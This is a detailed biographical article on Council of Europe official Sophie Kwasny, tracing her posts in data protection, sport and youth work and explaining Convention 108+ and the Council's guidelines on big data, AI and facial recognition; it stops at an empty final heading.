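# Sophie Kwasny's career at the Council of Europe

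## The Council of Europe and Kwasny's early career

Sophie Kwasny is a lawyer and long-serving official of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is based in Strasbourg and is separate from the European Union. Kwasny is head of education, training and cooperation in its Youth Department, which is responsible for youth policy, funding, training and the two European Youth Centres. In *The Council of Europe is an international actor*, Bilal Ata Aktas describes meeting her in September 2025, a few weeks after she started the job. The most recent dated use of her title is from 26 May 2026, in EuroDIG's *Intergenerational dialogue* (2026), the record of a session at an annual European conference on internet governance.

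Before that she worked in sport, and before that in data protection. By 30 June 2023, when she was a closing speaker at a conference on sport and human rights, she led the Sport Division and was Executive Secretary of the Enlarged Partial Agreement on Sport (EPAS), through which participating states cooperate on sport policy. The speakers' biographies in the Council of Europe's *Forum on Sport and Human Rights (Third edition)* (2023) also show that Isabelle Servoz-Gallucci had become Head of the Data Protection Unit in June 2021. Some online pages are years out of date on this point. *Sophie Kwasny*, an undated profile, still lists her data protection post as "Present".

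| Period | Post or work | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1998 to about 2008–2011 | Prison reform, medical and social insurance, judicial independence, nationality law; job titles unknown | Inferred from the years of service in later biographies |
| About 2008–2011 to about June 2021 | Data protection, including the post of Head of the Data Protection Unit | Start inferred from the undated profile *Sophie Kwasny*; end inferred from the successor's arrival |
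| About 2021 to about summer 2025 | Head of the Sport Division and Executive Secretary of EPAS | Firm for 30 June 2023, from the Council of Europe; both ends inferred from the neighbouring posts |
| About August 2025 to at least 26 May 2026 | Head of Education, Training and Cooperation, Youth Department | Approximate start from Aktas; latest date from EuroDIG |

### The organisation and its data protection treaty

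Ten states founded the Council of Europe on 5 May 1949 by the Treaty of London, according to the Council's presentation of its Youth Department. The European Union is a separate body with fewer members, and it keeps an ambassador to the Council in Strasbourg. The Council works mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them, rather than by passing laws as the Union does. It has more than 200 of these treaties, according to Strasbourg-Europe, a French-language information site. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950.

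Two groups work on a text of this kind. Representatives of the member states sit on committees, speak for their governments and take the decisions. The Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, prepares the meetings, writes papers and drafts, and follows up the committees' decisions. Its members are independent of their own states and work under a Secretary General elected by the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, according to Strasbourg-Europe. The Committee of Ministers, where each member state has a seat, makes the final decision to adopt a treaty. Every post that Kwasny is known to have held is in the Secretariat. An official there can shape a text a good deal but has no vote on it, so the text a committee adopts is not in itself evidence of what she wrote or thought.

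The treaty at the centre of her data protection years is Convention 108, which opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and came into force in 1985. Each state that joins must write a set of principles into its own law, for public bodies and private companies alike. In outline, anyone who processes personal data by automatic means must:

- obtain the data fairly and lawfully, and store them for specified and legitimate purposes;
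- hold only data that are accurate, relevant and not excessive for those purposes;
- keep them in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires;
- secure them against loss and unauthorised access.

The treaty prohibits automatic processing of data on racial origin, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions unless national law provides special safeguards. It gives people the right to find out whether a file on them exists, see what it contains and have errors corrected. As a rule, one party to the treaty may not block data transfers to another on privacy grounds alone.

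By May 2025, all 46 Council of Europe member states and nine other states had ratified the convention, according to the organisation's *Activity Report* (2025). Data Protection Commissioner Jean-Philippe Walter, who wrote the report, calls the treaty "the only legally binding international data protection instrument". This is slightly overstated, since an African Union convention that also covers personal data came into force in 2023. At the time of the report, Convention 108+, the version modernised by a 2018 amending protocol, had 33 of the 38 ratifications it needed.

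### The committee, its Bureau and the Unit

The parties to Convention 108 meet in a Consultative Committee, usually called the T-PD. It can propose amendments to the treaty and better ways of applying it, and give an opinion when a party asks how a provision applies. It does not hear complaints from individuals or impose fines. The committee has held fewer than two plenary meetings a year on average. The Council of Europe dates the 36th to June 2018 and expected the 48th by the end of June 2025. A small elected group, the Bureau, prepares the committee's work between plenaries.

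The people who sit on these bodies generally have other jobs at home. Walter chaired the T-PD from 2000 to 2004 and again from 2010 to 2016, and through all of that time was Switzerland's deputy federal data protection commissioner. Pablo Manuel Mateos Gascueña, a Bureau member in 2023, worked in the international division of the Spanish data protection authority. One example of what the committee produces is its opinion on the data protection provisions of the Macolin Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty against the manipulation of sports competitions. Catherine Pozzo di Borgo, vice-president of the committee from 2010 to 2014, drafted it. (The Macolin Convention later came within Kwasny's own field, when she moved to the Sport Division.)

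Because the T-PD's members meet so seldom, the continuous work falls to the Data Protection Unit, the part of the Secretariat that serves the committee and works on data protection policy. In 2023 the Unit's head, Servoz-Gallucci, was also Secretary of the committee. Council of Europe biographies from that year describe some of the staff's work besides preparing meetings, including work in countries outside the organisation's membership. Anne Boyer, a programme manager, had spent seven years promoting Convention 108 in several countries, and ran cooperation programmes in Africa, mostly in the north. Peter Kimpian, also a programme manager, dealt with privacy in law enforcement and national security, internet governance, and putting Convention 108+ into practice. He had also worked on technical assistance for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that were drafting privacy laws.

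The Data Protection Commissioner is separate from the Unit, despite the similar title. The Unit deals with the treaty and the states that have joined it or might join, while the Commissioner oversees how the Council of Europe itself handles personal data, including data about its staff. The office dates back to a regulation that the Secretary General issued on 17 April 1989, and new rules took effect on 1 January 2023. In his report for June 2024 to May 2025, Walter found no legal basis for human resources' practice of publishing the names of internal job applicants on the intranet, and recommended that it stop. He also repeated his view that biometric checks for access to the buildings were neither necessary nor appropriate.

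Until Convention 108+ comes into force, the member states' representatives on the T-PD elect the Commissioner. They chose Walter in June 2018 and again in June 2021. None of Kwasny's biographies lists Commissioner among her posts.

### Education and first subjects

The only publicly known detail of Kwasny's education is that she has a law degree from Strasbourg. The English biographies call her a graduate of "the Strasbourg Law University", which is not the name of any institution. The French half of the Brussels Privacy Hub's *Mini bio* gives the University of Strasbourg, though this may be modern shorthand. In the 1990s the city's law faculty belonged to Robert Schuman University, which merged into the present University of Strasbourg in 2009, so a graduate of those years would have had a diploma from Robert Schuman. None of the biographies gives the degree's year, level or specialisation.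 Aktas calls her a lawyer by training, which fits the degree but does not imply that she ever practised at the bar.

Her early work is known only as a list of subjects. The Brussels text lists prison reform, medical insurance, the independence of the judiciary and nationality law. The French version has medical and social insurance instead of medical insurance alone. By June 2023, the list included data protection as a past subject and no longer mentioned insurance. Nothing suggests that the order is chronological, and the phrase "a variety of topics ranging from" allows for other subjects.

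No known meeting report or list of participants links any of the four subjects to a job title, committee or year. The archives may well hold such papers, since Secretariat staff commonly appear in the attendance lists of the committees they serve. Without them, the subjects are too broad to identify a post. Between 1998 and 2010 the Council of Europe set up an advisory council of judges (in 2000), revised its European Prison Rules (in 2006) and ran legal cooperation programmes with individual states. Kwasny may or may not have worked on any of these. Insurance is even more ambiguous, since it could mean social security standards for member states or the cover that an international organisation has to arrange for its own employees. Work on the latter would have been internal administration.

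The Council of Europe's own account is fullest on nationality law. Its *Committee of experts on nationality (CJ-NA)* describes an intergovernmental committee that drafted the European Convention on Nationality, a treaty on how people acquire and lose citizenship. A smaller group of specialists replaced the committee in 2008 and met three times that year. The Council held conferences on nationality in 1999, 2001, 2004 and 2010, and its experts commented on draft nationality laws for individual governments. Most of this happened in years when Kwasny could have been working on the subject, but the account names no staff, and the overlap in dates does not show that she served this particular committee.

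### The year of joining

None of the biographies gives the year Kwasny joined the Council of Europe. Her entry in the 2023 conference biographies gives only her length of service, so the year has to be calculated from that. The same biographies give a joining date of 2003 for Servoz-Gallucci and July 2001 for Gioia Scappucci, who runs the secretariat of a committee on child protection.

That entry is the best starting point because it belongs to a dated event and the speakers supplied their own texts. It gives her 25 years of service in June 2023, which would mean she joined in mid-1998. She may have written the text before the conference, but it already lists her in the Sport Division, and she probably did not move there before about June 2021. If the 25 years is exact, she therefore joined between mid-1996 and mid-1998. If she rounded up from 24, she could have joined as late as 1999.

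According to the Brussels biography, Kwasny had worked for the organisation for "over 20 years". The text is undated, but the document's file name contains the year 2019, and the file name of the portrait inside it contains 2018. If the text is from 2019, she joined before the end of 1999. Together, the two biographies point to about 1998, give or take a year or so. It is also unclear what counted as joining, since a first temporary contract could have preceded a permanent appointment by some time.

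Other biographies add little. SEEDIG's *Sophie Kwasny* (2020), from the site of a regional internet governance meeting, gives the same "over 20 years" in nearly the same words as the Brussels text. It is almost certainly the same biography reused, so it should not count as independent evidence. Even if it did, a 2020 date would show only that she had joined before the end of 2000.

The undated texts cannot establish when she joined. The World Trade Symposium's *Sophie Kwasny* gives the figure as "20 years" but does not indicate when the count ended. She would have joined in 1996 if the text was written in 2016, or in 2000 if it was written in 2020. One could date the text to 2018 by assuming that she joined in 1998, but the text could not then be used as evidence for 1998.

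The profile *Sophie Kwasny*, which still marks the data protection post as "Present", is riskier because readers may count back from today. A reader in late 2026 would correctly infer from "over 20 years" that she joined before 2006, but would wrongly infer from "ten years ago" that she started in data protection in 2016. If she joined in about 1998, the profile dates from 2018 or later. It must also date from before she left the Unit in about June 2021, unless it was already out of date when it first appeared. Ten years before that window is 2008 to 2011, the closest the biographies come to dating her move into data protection.

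## Head of the Data Protection Unit: dates, duties and colleagues

Participant lists from the T-PD's meetings, which give the titles of Secretariat staff, narrow the range of 2008 to 2011 for Kwasny's move into data protection. The Council of Europe's *25ème réunion* (2009), the report of the September 2009 plenary, lists Kateryna Gayevska as Secretary of the T-PD and does not mention Kwasny. Gayevska still held the post in early June 2010, and Kwasny held it by the plenary that opened on 29 November 2011, so Kwasny became Secretary at some point in those 18 months.

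### The start of the post

Kwasny attended the June 2010 meeting as "Acting Secretary of the CDCJ", the European Committee on Legal Co-operation, according to the Council of Europe's *26th Plenary meeting* (2010). This is her only known job title from before she served the T-PD. The document lists her under the heading "Data Protection", but this is weak evidence that she already worked mainly on data protection, since the same heading includes Edo Korljan, the secretary of a different committee, the CJ-FA.

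She had a good reason to attend, however. In March 2008 the Committee of Ministers had told the CDCJ to prepare a recommendation on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict people's preferences or behaviour, in close cooperation with the T-PD. The June 2010 meeting adopted the draft and sent it to the CDCJ for approval, so Kwasny would soon have to handle it. If she counts that as data protection work, she had started by mid-2010, and possibly earlier. If she counts only from her appointment as T-PD Secretary, the start could be as late as 2011. The undated profile that puts her start "ten years ago" would then date from about 2020 or the first half of 2021, if the ten years are not approximate.

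It is harder to date Kwasny's title of "Head of Unit" than her work in the role. The Council of Europe's *27th Plenary meeting* (2011) lists her as "Secretary of the TPD" in a Data Protection and Cybercrime Division headed by Alexander Seger. Some ten weeks later, the Council of Europe's *26th T-PD Bureau Meeting* (2012) lists her first under the heading "Data Protection Unit", again as Secretary of the T-PD. The November agenda included a new organisation chart for the whole directorate general, so the Unit may have come out of that reorganisation. Seger is not on the February list, which could mean that data protection had left his division, or only that he did not attend.

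Even in 2019 the committee's lists call Kwasny "Secretary of the Committee of Convention 108" and not Head of Unit. This probably reflects how the Secretariat drew up the lists. Seger, a head of division in 2011, appears in June 2019 only as Executive Secretary of the cybercrime treaty's committee. Her successor, Servoz-Gallucci, already had both titles in ITU's *Final Agenda Data Protection Executive Trainings RCs UNCTs Europe Central Asia*, a programme from the UN's telecommunications agency. (It gives no year beside the session dates, but Thursday 28 October and Thursday 4 November fit 2021.)

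*Interview Sophie Kwasny*, which Global Data Review conducted at the first African regional conference on data protection and privacy, identifies her as head of the Unit. The conference was almost certainly the one held in Accra on 24–27 June 2019, which is in the T-PD's calendar of events. Kwasny most likely ran the Unit from early 2012, when it first appears under that name, but this is inferred from her place in a list, not from a record of her appointment.

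### The end of the post

Kwasny was still Secretary at the November 2019 plenary, and SEEDIG's 2020 biography describes her as Head of Unit. She had left the post by June 2021, when Servoz-Gallucci arrived, but she could have moved weeks or months earlier while a colleague covered it.

Around the time of the change, the Bureau met by videoconference on 24–26 March 2021 (Council of Europe, *52nd meeting of the Bureau*, 2021) and the full committee met on 28–30 June (Council of Europe, *41st Plenary meeting*, 2021). If the handover was direct, Kwasny probably still headed the unit at the March meeting, and the June plenary was probably the first for her successor, Servoz-Gallucci.

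### One meeting, from agenda to report

Her biographies briefly describe the job as responsibility for standard-setting and policy on data protection and privacy. The plenary of 13–14 June 2019, which brought 128 people to Strasbourg and had 19 agenda items, gives a better idea of the daily work.

Preparation was well under way by 20 March, when the Bureau began a three-day meeting in Paris. The Council of Europe's *47th meeting of the Bureau* (2019) records that members heard a lawyer and a company founder speak on facial recognition, and a campaigner on children's data in schools. They then instructed the Secretariat to add both subjects and a review of the profiling recommendation to the draft work programme for 2020–2021, and to circulate the draft for comment. They also approved the draft agenda for June.

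Somebody had picked these subjects and invited the speakers before the Bureau discussed them. The Unit probably had most influence at this stage, though members could also suggest subjects and the report does not show who suggested each one. The Secretariat presumably drafted the agenda too, which gave it another chance to influence the meeting. Most items have a line headed "Required action", where delegates could see in advance whether they would only take note of something, discuss it or adopt it.

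People outside the Unit wrote most of the specialist papers. Cécile de Terwangne, a law professor at Namur, presented the drafts on how to check that states comply with Convention 108+, and the Bureau left them open for written comments until 26 April. Gert Vermeulen, a criminal law professor at Ghent, wrote on police access to data held in other countries.

In June, according to the Council of Europe's *38th Plenary meeting* (2019), the delegates:

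- took all three subjects from March into the work programme;
- set up a working group of Bureau members and interested delegations to continue with de Terwangne's drafts;
- confirmed that new requests to join should be examined in light of Convention 108+;
- told the Secretariat to prepare a draft opinion on Costa Rica's request to join.

The Costa Rica instruction shows the limits of the post fairly precisely. Kwasny's staff would write the first version, which matters because a committee that meets for two days tends to work from the text in front of it. But they had to base it on criteria in an existing committee document, and the T-PD must approve its own opinions. The Committee of Ministers then invites the non-member state.

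Two parts of the Secretariat were on different sides of another item. Vermeulen's paper concerned a planned protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. In March the Bureau had asked the people drafting the protocol for more transparency. In June Seger came to speak for the cybercrime committee. His secretariat and some delegations thought the T-PD should receive a formal request for an opinion at a later stage. Seger and Kwasny worked in the same department by then, but neither could settle a question between two committees of states. The delegates stressed that each government needed better internal coordination and repeated that the protocol should contain specific privacy safeguards.

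The T-PD gave an opinion in November, and the Secretariat was instructed to send it to the cybercrime committee, according to the Council of Europe's *39th Plenary meeting* (2019). When the subject came up again in 2020, the T-PD asked the Bureau, not the Unit, to prepare its position on the protocol's data protection rules, the Council of Europe reported.

The abridged report of the June meeting is dated 14 June, the meeting's last day. It consists mainly of what the committee noted, decided and instructed. Kwasny's name appears only in the list of participants, and whatever she told the meeting comes under "information provided by the Secretariat". The Council of Europe's *26th plenary meeting* (2011), an older and fuller report on the June 2010 session, goes through the arguments over the profiling text clause by clause. It also notes where a majority overrode objections and that the United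 Kingdom abstained on the final vote. The draft of that report came out on 14 November 2011, more than 17 months after the meeting, so the shorter format had the advantage of speed.

Work on these subjects was still at an early stage in June. The experts returned in November with reports on facial recognition, education and profiling. The committee referred all three to the Bureau and gave delegations until 6 December to comment. In December, nine months after the first presentations in Paris, the Bureau discussed the papers on facial recognition and education and agreed to send out revised versions for more comments before its next meeting, according to the Council of Europe.

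### Advice, public comment and resources

The Secretariat could object to proposals as well as circulate them. At the February 2012 Bureau meeting, it warned that some ideas for revising the treaty would give the T-PD more than an advisory role. It asked for care to preserve the political role of the Committee of Ministers, avoid conflict with European Union rules and keep the treaty attractive to countries outside Europe. It had also written its own paper on how to monitor compliance. Kwasny attended the meeting, as did her director and another senior official, and the report does not identify who spoke for the Secretariat.

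The Unit also commented publicly without going through the committee. The Council of Europe's *comments by Data Protection Unit* welcomed a United Nations panel's report on digital cooperation and supported its emphasis on existing human rights treaties. The panel reported in June 2019, so the comments probably date from Kwasny's time, although they carry only the Unit's name.

Kwasny had little control over money and staff. Christos Giakoumopoulos, the Director General, briefed the June 2019 plenary on the budget, after the Secretary General had proposed a contingency plan. The Unit was small, judging by the staff who attended meetings. Three attended in February 2012, including Kwasny, when the Secretariat was advertising for national experts on secondment. Five attended in June 2019, two of them trainees.

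### Chairs, superiors and staff

The table covers only meetings whose participant lists include both Kwasny and the colleague. The lists show who held which function, but not how closely two people worked together from day to day.

| Colleague | Function at the time | Meetings with Kwasny |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Philippe Walter | Chair of the T-PD; later Data Protection Commissioner | June 2010, November 2011 and February 2012 as Chair; June and November 2019 as Commissioner |
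| Alessandra Pierucci | Administrator in the Secretariat; later Chair of the T-PD | November 2011 and February 2012 as administrator; June and November 2019 as Chair |
| Eva Souhrada-Kirchmayer | Austrian delegate; later Data Protection Commissioner | June 2010 as delegate; February 2012 as Commissioner |
| Jörg Polakiewicz | Head of the Law Reform Department; later Head of the Human Rights Policy and Development Department | June 2010, November 2011, February 2012 |
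| Jan Kleijssen | Director, Information Society and Action against Crime | November 2011, February 2012, November 2019 |
| Alexander Seger | Head of the Data Protection and Cybercrime Division; later Executive Secretary of the cybercrime committee | November 2011, June 2019 |
| Patrick Penninckx | Head of the Information Society Department | June and November 2019 |
| Peter Kimpian | Programme adviser in the Unit | June and November 2019 |

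Kwasny demonstrably served two chairs as Secretary, Walter and Pierucci. The Secretary prepares the meetings that the Chair runs, so they depend on each other in practice, but the Chair answers to the committee and is not the Secretary's superior. Souhrada-Kirchmayer presided over the September 2009 plenary, before Kwasny arrived, but only as First Vice-Chair, because the Chair, João Pedro Cabral of Portugal, could not come. Her documented overlap with Kwasny as officials began after the T-PD elected Souhrada-Kirchmayer Commissioner at the end of 2011.

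Pierucci joined the Bureau in 2009 as a delegate from the Italian data protection authority, and the T-PD re-elected her in June 2010 for a term until 2012. By November 2011 an Alessandra Pierucci was working in the Secretariat, listed directly below Kwasny, while someone else represented Italy. This is almost certainly the same person, because the Bureau of February 2012 no longer had an Italian member. By March 2019 she was back at the Italian authority and chaired the T-PD, so Kwasny was preparing meetings for a former Secretariat colleague.

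The hierarchy above Kwasny changed during her time. Polakiewicz was head of her department in June 2010, but by November 2011 he belonged to a different directorate. He still briefed the Bureau in February 2012 on the European Union's reform of its data protection law, by then as a senior colleague rather than her superior. Kleijssen was her director from 2011 at the latest, and by 2019 Penninckx's department was between them in the hierarchy. Penninckx's 2023 Council of Europe biography describes him as coordinating work on the media, internet governance, cybercrime and artificial intelligence as well as data protection, so the Unit was one of several parts of his department.

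Kimpian came to the Unit with experience of European Union negotiations on airline passenger data and of the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. He stayed on under Servoz-Gallucci, as did Anne Boyer, who appears in the 2019 lists as Anne Boyer-Donnard, principal administrative assistant. Kleijssen was still director in November 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *42nd Plenary meeting* (2021), and Penninckx still led the department in June 2023.

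## Modernising Convention 108 and the guidance on artificial intelligence

Kwasny's main task in data protection, according to her biographies, was modernising Convention 108. The project was already under way when she became Secretary of the T-PD. In September 2009, when Gayevska still held that post, the T-PD made amending the treaty the first priority of its work programme, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Explanatory report of the modernised version of Convention 108* (2013). Kwasny was still Secretary when the amending protocol opened for signature in 2018.

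### From the expert report to the protocol

The committee began by asking outside experts whether a treaty written in 1981 could still protect people on the internet. De Terwangne and Jean-Philippe Moiny, a doctoral researcher at Namur, delivered a 60-page report in November 2010. According to De Terwangne (2015), in *La réforme de la convention 108 du Conseil de l'Europe*, it identified a series of gaps that left individuals unprotected. The treaty was also too broad in one respect, because it had no exception for purely private use and so, on paper, applied even to an address book on a home computer.

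Between January and March 2011 the Council of Europe held an online consultation. Banks, insurers, marketing firms, public authorities, academics and campaign groups replied, some of them from North America, Senegal, Mauritius and Australia. *Report on the consultation on the modernisation of Convention 108* (de Terwangne and Moiny, 2011) records that all who answered the question wanted the treaty to stay simple, general and independent of any particular technology. A rule about one technology would become obsolete along with it. Several respondents added that a very detailed text would put off countries considering joining. Some proposed leaving the detail to separate texts, much as the T-PD later did with artificial intelligence.

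Respondents also unanimously supported keeping the police and the courts within the treaty. Most wanted an exception for individuals' personal and household use of data, but the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies objected that individuals with no commercial motive are behind many of the most intrusive uses. It preferred to give them lighter duties than companies have rather than exempt them.

The T-PD adopted its revised text in November 2012. The text replaced "automated data file", a term banking associations had criticised as dated, with "data processing". It kept the 1981 definition of personal data but proposed a new explanation, under which a person is identifiable if the data can single them out, for instance through an IP address or a phone, even if nobody knows their name. This matters for profiling, which often uses devices and account numbers.

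The text then went to an intergovernmental committee, the CAHDATA, where every member state had a delegate. It met from November 2013 and finished its work on 15–16 June 2016. The European Union was replacing its own data protection law in the same years, and De Terwangne considered it imperative that the two texts be fully consistent, because otherwise EU members would face contradictory obligations. The Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 27 April 2016, seven weeks before the CAHDATA's last meeting, and the timing was probably not a coincidence.

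Governments needed almost two more years to agree on the protocol. The Committee of Ministers was still negotiating some paragraphs, including parts of Articles 14 and 17, when it asked the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) for an opinion on the draft, according to a letter published by the Assembly. The ministers adopted the protocol at Elsinore, Denmark, on 18 May 2018, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), and it opened for signature in Strasbourg on 10 October.

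Kwasny made none of these decisions, but she probably provided continuity. The CAHDATA's papers were in the data protection section of the Council of Europe's website, which suggests that her Unit served that committee as well as the T-PD. If so, she followed the text from the committee's draft to the signing, while the T-PD changed chairs.

### A refused loan under Convention 108+

Suppose someone applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software calculates a credit score from the applicant's income, address and payment history, and refuses the loan within seconds, without any employee looking at the case.

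Under the 1981 treaty, the applicant can find out what data the bank holds and have errors corrected. But accurate data can still lead to a bad decision, and the 1981 text gives no right to question the decision itself.

Convention 108+ adds a right for people to have their views taken into account when a decision significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing. For example, a loan applicant could argue that a missed payment was the bank's mistake, or that the score assumes an unstable income when they have just started a permanent job. The bank would have to consider this, though it could still refuse the loan. A state may also authorise such decisions by law if the law contains suitable safeguards.

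The modernised treaty also adds a right to know the reasoning behind the processing. The official commentary printed in *Convention 108+* uses the example of credit scoring, where people should be able to learn the logic that produced a "yes" or "no", and not just the decision. It would therefore not be enough for a bank to write "your score was too low". If it explained that two late payments and a recent change of address had lowered the score most, the applicant could check those facts and dispute their relevance.

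The right to the reasoning is broader than the right to be heard. If a loan officer reads the file and makes a real decision that takes the score into account, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, so the right to be heard does not apply. The applicant can still ask for the reasoning, because the bank has applied the result of the processing to them. They could then demand corrections, object to further processing or complain to the national data protection authority.

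The weak point is that the treaty does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. If a machine-learning model combines hundreds of variables, the bank itself may struggle to give an explanation that is both short and accurate. Convention 108+ also requires organisations to examine the likely impact of their processing before they start, which may be a better time to check whether anyone can explain the model.

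The applicant would depend on national law for all of this. People in the European Union already have comparable rights under the GDPR, so the new treaty would make the most difference in non-EU countries with weaker laws.

### Ratification and entry into force

The protocol was originally to enter into force once every party to Convention 108 had ratified it. That did not happen within five years of its opening for signature, so since October 2023 it has needed 38 ratifications to enter into force, though only for the states that have ratified it.

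No more than 11 states had ratified by the time Kwasny left the Unit. Italy became the twelfth on 8 July 2021, according to the privacy blogger Dissent (2021) in *Italy, a 12th ratification for Convention 108+*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* shows that nine more states ratified between April and November 2023, around the end of the five-year period, but only three have done so since. Greece and Monaco ratified in March 2025, and Moldova became the 34th state to ratify on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

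The protocol therefore needed four more ratifications. The count was still 34 when the T-PD met on 9–11 June 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a series of monthly lists, shows no new ratification in September, October or the first days of November. A ratification in July or August remains possible, but the count was probably still 34 in early November.

In November 2025, 13 states had signed the treaty without ratifying it, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2025), so there are enough candidates for the four more ratifications it needs. The Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) reports that Monaco's ambassador, who chairs the ministers' group on legal questions, spoke at the June 2026 plenary of growing expectations that the treaty would soon enter into force. But at the pace since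 late 2023, those ratifications would take about three years.

### Guidelines on big data, AI and facial recognition

Convention 108+ does not mention artificial intelligence. The T-PD explained how it applies to particular technologies through non-binding guidelines. It adopted those on big data in January 2017, on artificial intelligence in January 2019 and on facial recognition in January 2021, when Kwasny was probably in her last months at the Unit.

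Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, drafted the big data guidelines for the committee. They cover the analysis of very large datasets to find patterns and predict behaviour. Under them, organisations should assess a project's legality and its social and ethical impact in advance, and publish the results unless the law protects them as secret. If the ethical impact could be high, they can consult an ethics committee. When there are signs of discrimination, it is up to the organisation to show that there was none.

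The guidelines also go further on human decisions than the treaty does. In the loan example, the bank's employee should be free to lend despite a low score if there are reasonable arguments for doing so, and should explain the reasoning to the applicant on request. This addresses a gap in the treaty's "solely automated" test, since an employee who always follows the score adds little protection. The guidelines give governments less to do. Governments should treat digital literacy as an essential part of education, and public bodies should check whether someone could combine the data they release with other data to identify people.

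The 2019 guidelines on AI build on an expert report that Mantelero also wrote. They have separate parts for industry and for governments. Developers, manufacturers and service providers should:

- examine the quality, origin and quantity of their training data, and remove what they do not need;
- check whether a model built for one setting is suitable for another;
- involve the people whom a system may affect in assessing its risks;
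- continue to monitor the system after its release;
- tell people when they are dealing with an AI application.

Under the guidelines, governments should give data protection authorities enough resources and make prior assessment, transparency and monitoring a condition of public contracts. These contract conditions may be the most practical measure, because a ministry can add them to its next contract without waiting for a new law. Governments should also protect officials' freedom to disagree with a system's recommendation. Much of the text for industry, by contrast, relies on goodwill. For example, companies are encouraged to consult independent experts but face no consequence if they don't.

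The facial recognition guidelines are stricter. Governments should specify in law when each use is allowed, and the police should use live recognition covertly only if it is strictly necessary and proportionate to prevent an imminent and substantial threat to public security. Using the technology solely to determine someone's skin colour, religion or ethnic origin should be illegal unless the law provides safeguards against discrimination. Private companies should not use it in places such as shopping centres to pick out people for marketing or private security. Public authorities should not, as a rule, rely on consent, because people are rarely in a position to refuse them. Developers have to train their systems on sufficiently varied faces and test their accuracy across different groups.

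Sandra Azria and Frédéric Wickert wrote the expert report behind these guidelines. The Secretariat's part in them is comparatively well documented, through the 2019 meetings where the Bureau and the T-PD took up the subject. Mantelero's role in the guidelines on big data and AI is clear, but how much of the wording came from the Unit is unknown. In its published comments on the 2019 United Nations report, the Unit credits the reference documents on both subjects to the Council of Europe as a whole.

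The committee has kept this way of working since Kwasny left. In June 2026 it was still drafting guidelines on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with contributions from outside experts Isabel Barberá and Murielle Popa-Fabre.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe also has a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which came from different committees. From 2019, an ad hoc committee, the CAHAI, studied whether a treaty was needed, and its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the text. The Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024, about three years after Kwasny had left the Unit.

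The treaty was not part of Kwasny's work or the T-PD's, though ideas could easily have passed between the two projects. Early work on the treaty overlapped with her last years there, and Mantelero also wrote a study for the CAHAI. In November 2025 the T-PD only took note of information about the treaty from the Secretariat.

The first states signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to it on 15 June 2026. The European Union ratified it on 15 May, the same day Moldova ratified Convention 108+.

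### Kwasny's own statements

On 27 January 2015, Kwasny sent a short message from her Council of Europe address to a privacy mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The message was part of a discussion about Europe's response to Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance.

Danny Weitzner, another participant, had pointed out that the European Union has no authority over its members' national security, including foreign intelligence gathering, so its planned directive on law enforcement would be "a good start, but not sufficient". Kwasny (2015) replied that "to the contrary national security is not excluded" from the European Convention on Human Rights or from Convention 108. She wrote that a state can limit privacy on security grounds, but the limit must be prescribed by law and necessary, which includes being proportionate.

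Kwasny's point was that European states have obligations besides EU law, which does not refute Weitzner, who was writing about the Union. The human rights convention supports her point well, because people can take a surveillance case to the court in Strasbourg. Convention 108 was a weaker example because it has no court and its 1981 text let states exclude, by declaration, certain categories of files, which could include security files. Convention 108+ removes that option, so her argument fits the modernised treaty better than the one in force when she wrote. Neither treaty binds the United States, whose surveillance was at the centre of Snowden's disclosures.

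In the same message, Kwasny pointed to a report on mass surveillance that the Parliamentary Assembly's legal committee had adopted the day before. She called it an "interesting call for action" and mentioned its support for the wide use of encryption. Her wording was sympathetic, but she was passing on the committee's proposals and did not explicitly endorse each one.

In a 2019 interview with Global Data Review in Accra, Kwasny discussed Convention 108+, support for countries with new privacy frameworks, and Africa's role in global data policy. The published summary lists these topics but does not quote her. Artificial intelligence is not among them, and the W3C message does not mention it either.

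*Privacy and Internet* (Vioiu, 2013) is a set of slides from ENOG, a forum for network operators in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The title slide lists the speaker as Loreta Vioiu of the Council of Europe's Internet Governance Unit and the date as September 2013. The slides are easy to misattribute because "Sophie Kwasny 16 June 2011" appears on every one, and some also carry Polakiewicz's name and a date in November 2011. They mention a declaration of June 2013 and a CAHDATA meeting in November of that year, so Vioiu evidently reused older slides without changing the footer.

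The talk is therefore not a statement by Kwasny, though she may have written some of the older text. But the footer suggests that she gave a presentation on Convention 108 on 16 June 2011, five months before the first plenary where she is listed as the T-PD's Secretary.

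## The sport and youth posts since 2021

Kwasny moved from data protection to sport in May 2021, when she became Head of the Sport Conventions Division, which served the committees of the Council of Europe's sport treaties. That date fits the arrival of her successor at the Data Protection Unit in June. By mid-January 2022 she was also running EPAS. The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Bureau of the EPAS Governing Board* (2022) records both moves. It reports on a videoconference on 17 January, where the chair, Alexandre Husting of Luxembourg, welcomed her as the new Executive Secretary.

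She told the same meeting, in January 2022, that she had worked for the organisation for nearly 25 years. The biography that gives her 25 years of service in June 2023 repeats text from the Council of Europe's *Forum on Sport and Human Rights (Second edition)* (2022), from an event on 30 November 2022. If she reached 25 years between January and November 2022, she joined in 1997. Both figures are probably rounded, but 1997 is a better estimate than 1998.

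### Frossard's departure and return

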